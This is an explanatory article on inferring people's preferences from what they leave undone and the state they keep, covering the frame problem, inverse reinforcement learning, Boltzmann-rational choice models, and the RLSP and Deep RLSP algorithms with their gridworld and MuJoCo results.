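# Inferring human preferences from what people leave undone and the state they keep

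## When doing nothing is evidence of a preference

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence other than their own account. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs a way to score outcomes as good or bad, but people find it hard to write that score down, so most methods infer it from what people do. A smaller group of methods uses what people leave undone, including the condition in which they keep a house or garden, the things they could do but never do, and the times they could object but stay silent. This is mainly evidence that people want something to stay as it is, a wish they rarely put into words.

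Doing nothing is ambiguous evidence of a preference. A man who never repaints his kitchen may love the colour. He may also have stopped noticing it, which is inertia, or face an obstacle, such as a lease that forbids painting. Whether his inaction shows contentment depends on how likely he would be to repaint if he were not content. Most of the methods researchers have built estimate this likelihood.

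### Why instructions leave out what should stay the same

Logicians ran into a version of this omission long before anyone tried to learn preferences from it. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that a machine reasoning about actions in formal logic needs rules for what each action does and for everything it does not do. In *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), McCarthy defined this difficulty, called the frame problem, as "avoiding having to state all the fluents that don't change" in rules about actions, where a fluent is a fact that can vary over time.

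The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules for these actions are that painting an object blue makes it blue and that moving it to the garden puts it there. It doesn't follow from these rules that the object is still blue, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One could add a rule for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties would require almost M × N such rules, or close to 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. Logicians instead formalised the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Working out how to handle exceptions took years, but the technical problem is now more or less solved.

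Instructions to a machine have a similar gap. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. Nothing reminds her, because the vase is already intact and her preference is satisfied. The logicians' remedy does not help here, because it lets the robot predict that an untouched vase will stay intact, but not whether anybody would mind if it broke. One response is to penalise the robot for any change it makes, but this also discourages the changes people want. Shah and colleagues propose instead that the robot learn from the vase's condition, since an intact vase in a busy room is what one would expect if the people there care about vases.

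### States, actions and reward functions

A state is a full description of the surroundings at one moment. In a garden, it includes the height of the hedge, the place of each tool, and whether any flowerpot is broken. An action is something a person or machine can do in one time step, such as clipping a metre of hedge. Usually one of the available actions is the no-op, which means doing nothing. The state can still change during a no-op, since hedges grow. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as those of one Saturday in the garden. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

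A reward function scores states by how much someone wants them. Shah and colleagues use a simple form, r(s) = θ·f(s), where f(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, called features, and θ is a list of weights. The score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. For a gardener, the features might be metres of hedge above head height and number of broken pots, with weights of −1 and −5. A hedge half a metre too tall with every pot whole scores −0.5, and a trim hedge with one smashed pot scores −5, so the gardener prefers the tall hedge. If the instructions omit the pots, their weight is in effect 0. The trim hedge with the smashed pot then scores 0, which is higher than −0.5, and a machine that follows the score will knock over pots whenever that saves it a step.

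Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, a neighbour who walks the long way round the lawn every morning, even when late, presumably puts a negative weight on trodden grass. Infants seem to reason in a similar way. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* cites evidence that ten-month-olds infer how much someone values a goal from how steep a hill that person will climb to reach it.

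A person's behavior is seldom consistent with only one reward function. Every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere, so total indifference fits anything a person does or fails to do. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform nearly as well as the expert it watched without recovering the expert's reward function. That is enough for copying the expert, but it is less useful when a robot has to act in situations where the person never acted, as it often will when given a new task.

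People also make mistakes, and a method that assumed perfect choices would treat every mistake as a preference. Most researchers therefore assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. If the rewards of two options differ by d, the probability of picking the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where β is the rationality parameter. At β = 1, this probability is 62% for a difference of 0.5 and 99% for a difference of 5. A shopper who slightly prefers one of two jams will often take the other, but will rarely take washing powder by mistake. At β = 0, both options are equally likely, so the choice reveals nothing about the person's preferences.

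The assumption remains standard. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe its use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method in which people compare a language model's answers. They object that a fixed β treats every error as random noise, whereas cognitive biases push errors in a particular direction. They lower β for comparisons that a second language model judges likely to be biased. The same objection applies to inaction, because inertia consistently pushes people toward doing nothing.

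### The uncut hedge

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a verdict on a particular piece of inaction. In odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable an observation is under one hypothesis as under another. Suppose a neighbour has left his hedge uncut all summer, and we want to know whether he is content with it. If contented people leave such a hedge uncut 95% of the time and discontented people 20%, the ratio is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. An observer who began at even odds should now think contentment 4.75 times as likely as discontent, which is a probability of about 83%.

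Suppose instead that the hedge is four metres tall, so that cutting it means hiring a contractor, and that discontented people leave it 90% of the time. The ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and a 50% probability that the neighbour is content with the hedge rises only to 51%. He has left the hedge alone in both cases, but this is weaker evidence when the hedge is tall because he would be more likely to leave it even if he were unhappy with it.

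Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a discontented owner who leaves the hedge 20% of the time would gain about 1.4 units of reward by cutting it, and one who leaves it 90% of the time would lose about 2.2. The contractor therefore reduces the reward from cutting by about 3.6 units. Strictly, the same reduction would apply to contented owners and raise their chance of leaving the hedge from 95% to 99.9%. The ratio would then be 1.11, so leaving the hedge would still be nearly worthless as evidence of contentment.

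Cutting the hedge would have been better evidence of the owner's preference than leaving it alone. When cutting is easy, 80% of discontented owners do it and 5% of contented ones do, so a freshly cut hedge favours discontent by 16 to 1. Even when cutting is hard, a cut hedge favours discontent by 2 to 1.

Longer observation adds limited evidence because the summers are not independent. The contractor's price that deterred the owner last year deters him this year too. Ten uncut summers at a ratio of 1.06 would multiply to about 1.7 only if each were an independent trial. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that no amount of observation helps when the ratio is exactly 1. If two possible worlds generate the same record of passive observations but differ in which action is best, a procedure that uses only the record gives the same mix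 of answers in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Doing better requires another kind of evidence, such as a direct question or an intervention like offering to cut the hedge for free.

### Choices from a set of options

The hedge owner had two options, and both were obvious. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a recipe for less obvious cases. They treat any human signal as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, even if nobody ever laid the options out. The recipe has two ingredients. One is the option set C. The other is a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, or to a probability distribution over several. The mapping is necessary because a reward function can score a robot's trajectory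 but has no score for a spoken sentence or the press of a button. When each option stands for a single trajectory, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The options that the person passed over enter the calculation through that sum. Bayes' rule then updates the observer's beliefs about r.

For example, a person with access to a robot's off switch can press it or do nothing. Pressing it stands for the trajectory in which the robot halts and stays where it is, while doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow. Someone who presses the switch probably preferred the halt, and by the same formula, someone who leaves it alone gives evidence of preferring the robot's plan. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses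 this framework with the same two options.

The state in which people keep a place can also be treated as a choice. Jeon and colleagues imagine a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet, and finds the carpet pristine. The options are the states in which people could have left the place. The grounding function maps each state to all the histories that end in it, weighted equally. The clean carpet then counts as a choice of a clean carpet over a trodden one, even though the robot never saw anyone choose.

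This version, from Jeon and colleagues, averages the rewards of all the pasts that lead to the observed state, whereas the original calculation by Shah and colleagues adds up the probabilities of those pasts. The difference matters for inaction. For example, a household that does not care about carpets might have 100 equally likely pasts, 95 of which leave a carpet in a little-used corner clean. On the original calculation, a clean carpet has a probability of 95% even if the household is indifferent, so seeing one can raise the odds that the household cares by a factor of at most 1.05. On the averaging version, an indifferent household values clean and trodden carpets equally, so each state gets a probability of one half and the factor can reach 2. The lower figure is the sensible one, because a state that would probably have come about anyway is weak evidence of what anyone wanted.

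Getting the option set wrong does more damage. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping and fewer peanuts. Freedman and colleagues then simulated people choosing routes across small grids with patches of lava, and compared a learner that was wrong about which routes each person could choose from with one that knew the true set.

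When the learner wrongly assumed that the person had extra routes, this did no harm on average if the best route was actually available. If the best route was one of the imaginary extras, the average loss was 0.23 units of reward. If the person also had routes that the learner had not considered, the average loss rose to 2.06 and the worst to 24.7. The median loss was zero throughout, so a minority of very bad cases produced these averages. In one such case, the person picked the better of two poor routes. The learner believed that shorter routes with less lava had been available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava. The tenant whose lease forbids painting is in a similar position.

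Effort also matters. In the formula of Jeon and colleagues, the person's choice depends only on the reward function that the robot ought to pursue, though they note that the formula could be extended to cover the person's own effort. For inaction, this extension is practically necessary, because the two hedges differed only in how much effort it took to cut them.

### States kept, actions not taken, responses not given

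Inaction reaches an observer in three forms, and each calls for a different option set.

A kept state is a condition of the world that someone has maintained, or at least not disturbed. The observer may never have seen the person act. The alternatives are the other states the person could have brought about. To weigh them, the observer needs some knowledge of how things change by themselves. Dust gathers in an attic without any effort, for example. But shoes do not line themselves up by a front door, as Jeon and colleagues remark, so a neat row of them is evidence that somebody made an effort.

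When a person does not take an action, an observer can infer a preference by comparing what the person does with the other actions open to them at each moment. The inference is strongest when the missing action would have served a goal that the person plainly has. Suppose a driver never takes the short cut past the school on her way to work. The short cut would save her time, so something must outweigh the saving. Her failure to use a road that leads out of town reveals nothing about that road, because it would not take her to work.

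A person can withhold a response only after somebody or something else has acted, as when a robot moves the furniture and its supervisor could object but does not. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several kinds of feedback at once, models when a supervisor stops a robot. At each step, the supervisor is more likely to stop the robot the further its actions so far have fallen short of the best available. The probability of a stop at step 20 therefore includes a factor for each of the nineteen steps at which the supervisor let the robot carry on.

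Suppose that, in such a model, one reward function implies a 10% chance that the supervisor calls a stop at each step, and another implies a 1% chance. Twenty steps without a stop have a probability of 12% under the first and 82% under the second, so the silence favors the second by a likelihood ratio of 6.7. If the supervisor has left the room, silence is certain under both reward functions, so the ratio is 1 and the silence is not evidence for either.

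A person may also leave out one response because they gave another. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's route around lava or switch the robot off. A learner that considered the unused option ruled out more reward functions and later chose better routes than one that considered only the feedback it received. For example, when the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, the learner could infer that reaching the goal mattered. The advantage depended on the person choosing sensibly between the two options. When the simulated person picked at random, assuming a deliberate choice badly misled the learner, and Jeon and colleagues advise against assuming this for people who choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

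## Inferring a reward function from one observed state

A household robot usually arrives after people have lived in the house for years, so at first it has only one observed state to learn from. Shah and colleagues developed Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) for this situation. The algorithm accounts for everything the resident, Alice, might have done before the robot arrived, and searches for the reward function under which the observed state is most likely.

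*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains the reasoning with the vase. If Alice did not care about it, she would probably have broken it at some point, and if she had wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. So she must want it intact. This argument is stronger the more chances she had to break it.

### An intact vase after ten steps

Suppose Alice has spent ten time steps beside the vase. At each step she has five moves, one of which breaks the vase. If she is indifferent to the vase, she moves at random and breaks it with probability 0.2 per step, so it survives ten steps with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107. Suppose also that a careful Alice would leave it intact with probability 0.99. If a robot sees the vase intact, the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.107, or about 9, and a robot that began at even odds should be about 90% confident that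 she cares about the vase.

If the vase stands somewhere Alice had no reason to go, it survives whether or not she cares about it, so the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing. The robot also learns nothing from actions that left no mark, even if she took them often. For example, the room that Shah and colleagues describe has carpets, but the observed state would be the same whatever Alice thought of walking on them.

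After twenty steps beside the vase, the ratio is about 85, but only if each step is a new chance to break it. The summers in the uncut hedge example were not separate chances in this way. RLSP models Alice as having no habits and choosing afresh at each step, given her reward function and the current state, so it can count one habit as many separate decisions to spare the vase.

### Summing over every possible past

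The calculation starts with a candidate set of weights θ and a single imagined past τ, which is a trajectory of T steps that ends when the robot arrives. Its probability is

p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × Π [ π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

The first factor is the probability of the starting state. For each step, π is the probability that Alice would take action aₜ if her weights were θ, and P is the probability that this action leads to the next state. The robot has to know P, the dynamics of its environment, in advance.

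Alice's policy π is a version of Boltzmann rationality for people who plan ahead. The probability that she takes an action grows exponentially with the total reward she can expect after it, so if she cares about the vase, she starts steering round it several steps away. The formula is π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q is that expected total, including a bonus for keeping her options open, and V makes the probabilities add up to 1.

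The robot did not see which past took place, so it adds up all those that end in the observed state, s₀:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), over every τ that ends in s₀

The best θ is the one that makes this sum largest. To find it, RLSP starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that raises the logarithm of the sum fastest. This direction is the gradient:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) × ∇ ln p(τ | θ)

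The gradient is an average of ∇ ln p(τ | θ) over possible pasts τ, where each term is the adjustment to the weights that would make that past more probable. Each past counts in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current weights. In a world without chance events, ∇ ln p(τ | θ) is the total of each feature along the past minus the total expected under the current weights for someone who starts from the same place.

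In the vase example, if the feature is the number of hits on the vase and we ignore planning, an indifferent Alice would hit it 10 × 0.2 = 2 times on average. But every past that ends with an intact vase contains no hits. The adjustment is therefore 0 − 2 = −2, and the weight on hits moves down from zero. When the weight reaches −5.5, the model predicts 0.01 hits, and the vase survives with probability 0.99.

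The predicted number of hits never reaches zero, so a more negative weight would always fit slightly better. Shah and colleagues keep the weight from growing without limit by adding a prior, a bell curve centred on zero that makes large weights less plausible from the start. The intact vase determines that the weight is negative, but much of its size depends on the prior they assume. In the vase example, the weight settles at about −0.9 if the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, and at about −1.7 if the standard deviation is 2.

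Five moves over ten steps make 9,765,625 possible sequences of actions, too many to simulate for each new θ. RLSP avoids listing them by using dynamic programming, which solves a problem one step at a time and reuses the results. It works backwards from the robot's arrival to find what Alice would do in each state, then forwards to find how probable each state is and what it contributes to the gradient. With 100 states, each pass covers 100 × 5 × 10 = 5,000 combinations of state, action and time step. RLSP still has to list every state. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) removes this requirement.

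### Combining the inferred reward with an instruction

A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would usually do nothing. RLSP assumes that Alice was steering towards the observed state, so the reward function it finds tends to score that state highest. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, his dissertation, calls this a "status quo bias". To get any work out of the robot, Shah and colleagues add the weights that Alice's instruction specifies:

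θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

θ_Alice is the reward RLSP inferred, θ_spec is the instruction, and λ sets how much the instruction counts. Suppose the instruction gives the robot 1 unit of reward for each step it spends at the purple door, and going through the vase gets it there two steps sooner. If the inferred weight on hitting the vase is −1.7, a robot with λ = 1 gains 2 and loses 1.7, so it breaks the vase. With λ = 0.5 it would gain only 1, so it goes around. Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method they tested, which is harder in a real house, where nobody has the true reward function to tune against.

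Adding the two sets of weights does not resolve a real conflict between them. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a messy room. The mess suggests that Alice cares little about tidiness, but she may have told the robot to tidy up. They write that the robot would ideally notice the conflict and ask her.

Shah and colleagues also tried putting the instruction into the prior, so that the robot began by assuming that Alice's weights were close to θ_spec. This worked about as well as adding, though perhaps slightly less reliably. It also assumes that the instruction resembles the preferences that shaped the room, which is odd because Alice gives an instruction when she wants something to change, so the two would probably differ.

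### Results in five gridworlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, small boards on which a robot moves from square to square. For each gridworld, they wrote a true reward function and an instruction that in most cases left out part of that function. They then measured the true reward the robot earned as a share of the maximum possible.

They compared RLSP with three other policies. The first only follows the instruction. The second adds a side-effect penalty for any difference between the current features and those of the observed state. The third uses relative reachability, a penalty for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The table gives the results when the robot knows where Alice started.

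| Gridworld | Instruction only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple collection | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, complete instruction | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, incomplete instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
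| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the room with the vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, and the robot went around the vase on its way to the purple door. RLSP also gave carpets a small positive weight, because most routes Alice could have taken to her own door crossed a carpet.

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because the penalty counted every change in the train's position and a broken train stays still. RLSP put no weight on the train's position, because the train would have moved whatever Alice wanted, so its position did not help explain the observed state.

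The apple world has three trees and a basket, and the robot has no instructions. The basket was empty when Alice started and held two apples when the robot arrived. RLSP inferred that she likes apples in baskets, and the robot went on picking them. The two penalties could not have produced this behavior, since neither gives the robot a reason to act. It is debatable whether a robot should take up a task nobody gave it, and Shah and colleagues warn that it might do such a task instead of the one Alice set.

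The battery world is a harder test for the penalties because the desired behaviour is itself a side effect. The train now stops after ten steps without a new battery. Alice started with only two batteries, and one is left. She wants the train running and the robot at the purple door. When the instruction mentioned only the door, both penalties discouraged the robot from using the last battery, and the train stopped. The RLSP robot delivered the battery and otherwise stayed at the door.

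It did so partly for the wrong reason. Alice's use of a battery is almost as consistent with disliking batteries as with wanting to keep the train running, and RLSP inferred both. This did no harm on the board, because the only thing to do with a battery there was to put it in the train. In a house, a robot with the same weights might throw the spare batteries away.

Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to demonstrate the method's properties, and they supplied both the dynamics and a short list of relevant features. The results show that one state can contain enough information to recover an omitted preference, but not how often a real room contains that much.

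### What the robot knows about the past

RLSP failed with the far-away vase because Alice had started in the bottom left corner, and no sensible route from there to her goal passed near it. We would expect the vase to be intact whether or not she cared about breaking it. RLSP therefore gave broken vases a weight of almost zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its own goal.

When Shah and colleagues did not tell the robot where Alice had started, it treated every starting state as equally likely and left the vase intact. Alice might have started at the purple door, and the shortest route from there to her goal would have gone through the vase. The unbroken vase was therefore evidence that she cared about it.

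In the earlier example, suppose the robot thinks Alice is equally likely to have spent her ten steps beside the vase or far away from it. An indifferent Alice then leaves it intact with probability (0.107 + 1)/2 = 0.55, and a careful one with probability (0.99 + 1)/2 = 0.995. The ratio, 1.8, is above the correct value of 1 for a vase she was never near and well below the correct value of 9 for one she stood beside all along. In the experiments, withholding the starting point likewise made the weight on broken vases less negative in the original room.

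Shah and colleagues say that uncertainty stopped RLSP from overfitting to the few pasts that fit a known starting point. It did remove one such error, the liking for carpets. But the robot's success with the far-away vase was partly luck, because it inferred Alice's concern from routes she had not taken. With a ratio of 1, a robot should fall back on its prior, which in these experiments treated broken vases as neutral. A prior in which people usually dislike breakages would have protected the vase without any mistake about the past.

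The robot also has to assume a value for T, which is how long Alice had been acting. Performance fell when the assumed T was too short, because someone who has taken only one or two actions could have been pursuing almost any goal. RLSP could therefore infer little about what Alice wanted.

If the assumed T was too long, RLSP still inferred correctly what the robot should not do. A vase that is assumed to have survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice was careful, so the error makes the robot more cautious. But RLSP became worse at inferring what the robot should do. Picking only two apples in a hundred steps suggests that Alice hardly cares for apples, since she could have picked many more. In the battery world, the only past that fitted a hundred steps was one in which she waited until the 98th to replace the battery, which makes little sense under any reward function. Even then,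 the robot did about as well as if it had followed the instruction alone.

### Dust that nobody wanted

Rohin Shah, one of the two lead authors, published a list of the method's weaknesses soon after the paper came out. Several of them would lead RLSP to infer the wrong preferences from the state of an ordinary house.

Dust settles without any help, so a vase will probably be dusty whether Alice likes dust or has never thought about it. If the probability of a dusty vase is 0.99 when she likes dust and 0.95 when she is indifferent, the ratio is 1.04, and the robot rightly learns almost nothing from seeing one. A robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but does not know that dust settles might expect an indifferent Alice to end up with a dusty vase only 5% of the time. The ratio would then be about 20, and the robot would conclude that Alice wants her vase dusty.

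A robot that doesn't know the dynamics could still look for regularities and preserve them. Shah pointed out that this might lead it to stop people from putting up warning signs near cliffs, since most cliffs have none. He was not very worried about the need to know the dynamics, because how the world works is a matter of fact that a capable AI system should be able to learn.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for more concern. It studies learners that see a person's entire policy, which is far more than RLSP sees, and measures error in the inferred reward function from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the function ranks all policies correctly. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or about how heavily the person discounts the future, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.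 Being wrong about the rationality parameter β does not have this effect.

These are worst-case results, and they do not apply directly to RLSP. Skalse and Abate assume a person who plans indefinitely and discounts later rewards, whereas Alice plans for a fixed number of steps. Their worst cases also depend on a very wide range of possible reward functions. They note that restricting the range might avoid the problem, as long as it still includes the true reward function. RLSP restricts the range to weighted sums of a few features.

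RLSP depends heavily on that restriction. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes recovering rewards as ill-posed even from a full record of behaviour, and a single state rules out fewer reward functions still. If RLSP could consider any function of the state, it would typically find one that gives 1 to the observed state and 0 to everything else. That reward function would explain the evidence but be useless as a guide to action. A list of features such as "broken vases" excludes it, but whoever writes the list has already decided which differences might matter to Alice. Shah was unsure whether a good set of features is a matter of fact or of values.

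### Moving boxes, air and other people

Suppose the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and finds her living room full of boxes. RLSP assumes that she stopped acting when the robot arrived, so the robot may infer that she likes living among boxes for its own sake. If the model allowed for her to keep acting, the robot could interpret the boxes as a step in a longer plan. Shah says there was no good reason for this assumption. He and his colleagues had carried it over from a standard method for learning from demonstrations, where it is more reasonable, and noticed the mistake when the work was nearly done.

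RLSP infers no preference for oxygen in the atmosphere, although people want it, because the oxygen would be there whether or not they cared. The method might even conclude that people want more carbon dioxide, since they have acted in ways that add it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots, which can do little to the atmosphere, but a possibly important one for more capable systems. Evolution has adapted people to many conditions they never had to create, and a system powerful enough to alter those conditions would find no evidence of human effort to show that people want them.

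RLSP also assumes that one person produced the observed state. In a shared house, an open window may mean only that the person who likes fresh air was the last to leave the room. Averaging two residents' preferences might lead to a half-open window, which neither of them would choose.

Learning from several people could also help. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest dividing Alice's reward function into the task she was pursuing, such as reaching the black door, and the things she wanted to keep unchanged, such as the vase. A robot with its own task needs only the second part. One state left by one person is not enough to separate the two parts, but people with very different tasks mostly agree that vases should stay whole. A model in which each person has a separate task and everyone shares the remaining preferences could use that agreement to distinguish the shared preferences from the tasks.

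Shah also lists changing preferences as a gap, because Alice's preferences stay fixed in RLSP. A resident who is still learning what she likes will leave behind the results of her experiments as well as her settled choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this problem for an observer who can watch the person's actions as she learns, which provides much more information than a robot gets from one look at a room.

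Some states persist although hardly anyone wants them. When asked about hunger, Shah said that a robot able to see the whole world would notice the trucks and cargo ships that carry food and infer that people care about being fed. It might also infer from the size of aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. He thought this might be the wrong lesson, but in some sense an accurate one, judging by what those countries do. Such an inference is sound only if people could have spent more. When a hungry person has no money, their not buying food doesn't show that they want it only weakly, and RLSP can account for this only if its model of the world includes the lack of money.

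### What Shah expected the method to achieve

One reader of Shah's post doubted that the robot needed to simulate the past. The reader argued that human surroundings are unusually orderly, so a robot could avoid most damage by avoiding changes that create disorder or are hard to reverse. It would go round a fine vase, but might risk knocking over a cheap plastic one if there were spares in the storeroom. Shah replied that almost everything people want done is also irreversible or creates disorder. His main claim was that the observed state contains information about preferences that can in principle be extracted, and he was not committed to doing so by simulating the past.

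Another reader asked which part of an AI system built on RLSP would prevent a catastrophe. Shah replied that RLSP was not meant to. He said it had "the weaker goal of preventing some bad outcomes", along with learning more about people's preferences without asking more of them. If pressed, he would make it one component of a system that follows human norms, but he said it solved none of the theoretical problems with such systems.

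He also warned against treating the inferred reward function as a utility function to maximise. RLSP assumes that Alice's results are nearly the best she could achieve, apart from random slips. Without a good model of her mistakes, the robot cannot infer where she fell short of what she wanted, so it has little basis for improving on the state she left. It will mostly leave things as they are. This is useful when the inferred reward serves as a check on another goal, but a robot with no other goal would have almost nothing to do.

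Shah expected ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to do better than RLSP if one could record many people's behaviour for a year, because it would have much more data. He also thought RLSP was more fragile, since slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions could produce large errors in the inferred reward. RLSP's pull towards the observed state might make its reward function somewhat safer to maximise, but he thought maximising either method's reward function would turn out badly.

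## Reading kept states without listing every possible past

RLSP adds up every past that could have led to the observed state, so it works only where the states are few enough to list. A robot with several joints has infinitely many states, because each joint can be at any angle and turning at any speed. The robot can instead simulate a few hundred plausible pasts, working backwards from what it sees. People who walk into an empty room seem to do something similar in their heads. Several groups building tidying robots ignore the past and train the robots on examples of finished arrangements. This is easier, but it loses RLSP's way of telling a chosen state from an accidental one.

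### Simulating Alice backwards

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner and colleagues) introduces Deep RLSP, which keeps RLSP's gradient, an average over possible pasts, but estimates it from a sample of 200 pasts. Drawing that sample is the hard part, because if we simulate Alice forwards from some starting point, she will hardly ever end up in exactly the state the robot saw. Deep RLSP therefore starts from that state and simulates backwards in time.

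Each backward step needs two models. The inverse policy guesses which action Alice has just taken, given the state she ended up in, and the inverse dynamics guesses which state she took it from. The probability of a whole past is the product of these guesses over all its steps:

p(past | s₀, θ) = Π [ p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, θ) × p(sₜ | aₜ, sₜ₊₁, θ) ]

Both models are neural networks. Lindner and colleagues train the inverse dynamics model on a thousand runs of random movement. They retrain the inverse policy each time their estimate of Alice's weights changes, because people with different aims reach the same state in different ways.

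One update to the weights then goes as follows:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state and total each feature along the way.
2. From the point where that simulation ends, simulate forwards for the same number of steps, using a person who has the current weights, and total each feature again.
3. Subtract the second total from the first and adjust the weights in the direction of the difference.

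Suppose the current weights wrongly imply that Alice likes breaking vases. The backward simulations contain only intact vases because they have to end with an intact vase, while the forward simulations contain broken ones. This difference lowers the weight on broken vases. The weights stop changing once the totals from the two sets of simulations agree.

RLSP also needed a handwritten list of features. Deep RLSP instead learns its features with an autoencoder, a network trained to turn each state into thirty numbers, which serve as the features, and then rebuild the state from them. Lindner and colleagues did not use the gradient to learn the features, because that would probably have produced a reward function that only picks out the observed state, as would happen with RLSP without its list.

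An autoencoder trained on random movement encodes whatever varies during that movement, whether or not anyone cares about it. This would not have worked in the gridworlds of Shah and colleagues, because nothing about the purple door distinguishes it from any other square. For those gridworlds, Lindner and colleagues supplied the original features by hand, and Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour wherever RLSP had.

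Deep RLSP cannot take into account where Alice started, because it trains its backward models on movements from many starting points. RLSP could, and this determined what it learned from the far-away vase. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Alice walking out of San Francisco airport. An observer who knows that she set out from New York should infer a different flight than one who knows that she set out from Tokyo.

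In exchange, the assumed length of the past matters much less. Deep RLSP begins with pasts of one step and lengthens them gradually to ten. When Lindner and colleagues tried up to thirty steps, results got worse, apparently because small errors in the inverse dynamics build up with each step.

Without a starting state, Deep RLSP could in principle infer a past in which Alice did nothing and everything was already as it is now. Lindner and colleagues did not see this happen, but they tested the method on moving bodies. The problem is probably a greater concern in a house where little has moved for years.

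### One frame of a running cheetah

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a pole that has to stay balanced on a cart, a flat two-legged body called the half-cheetah, and a one-legged hopper. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward function and took one or more states from its runs. They used Deep RLSP to infer a reward function from these states alone, then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and scored that policy with the true one.

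They also tried a much simpler method that makes no attempt to reconstruct the past. It rewards the robot for having features similar to those of the observed state. These are the average scores when each method saw one state:

| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Similarity to observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
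| Hopper moves forwards, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The pole is the only task in the table where simulating the past helped, and the evidence there is weak. Its score of 303 is an average of three runs with a standard error of 299, which means that one run scored about 900 and the other two almost nothing. The pole is also the only task for which Lindner and colleagues added the expert's movements to the training data, because a pole moved at random falls over before the networks can learn what a balanced one looks like. An existing imitation method scored a perfect 1,000 on this task, although it was also given the expert's action and the state that followed.

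On the cheetah running backwards, the similarity method reached 93% of the expert's score and Deep RLSP reached 43%. A state in MuJoCo includes each joint's speed as well as its position, so a single frame of a cheetah running backwards contains the backward motion. A policy trained to resemble that frame will run backwards too, so the similarity method doesn't have to work out how the cheetah got there. With ten states, Deep RLSP caught up on running forwards (6,917 against 6,245) but stayed far behind on running backwards.

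The similarity method also benefited from an expert whose posture almost entirely served a single goal, with nothing incidental like the dust on Alice's vase. The method made mistakes in the gridworlds, which contain things that Alice did not want for their own sake. Because she had one battery left, the reward it inferred discouraged using up batteries. It also rewarded the robot for staying where Alice had stood, so the robot avoided the furthest apple tree. These results suggest that copying an observed state is enough when the person chose everything in it. The case for simulating the past rests on states that are partly by-products or accidents, which are common in houses.

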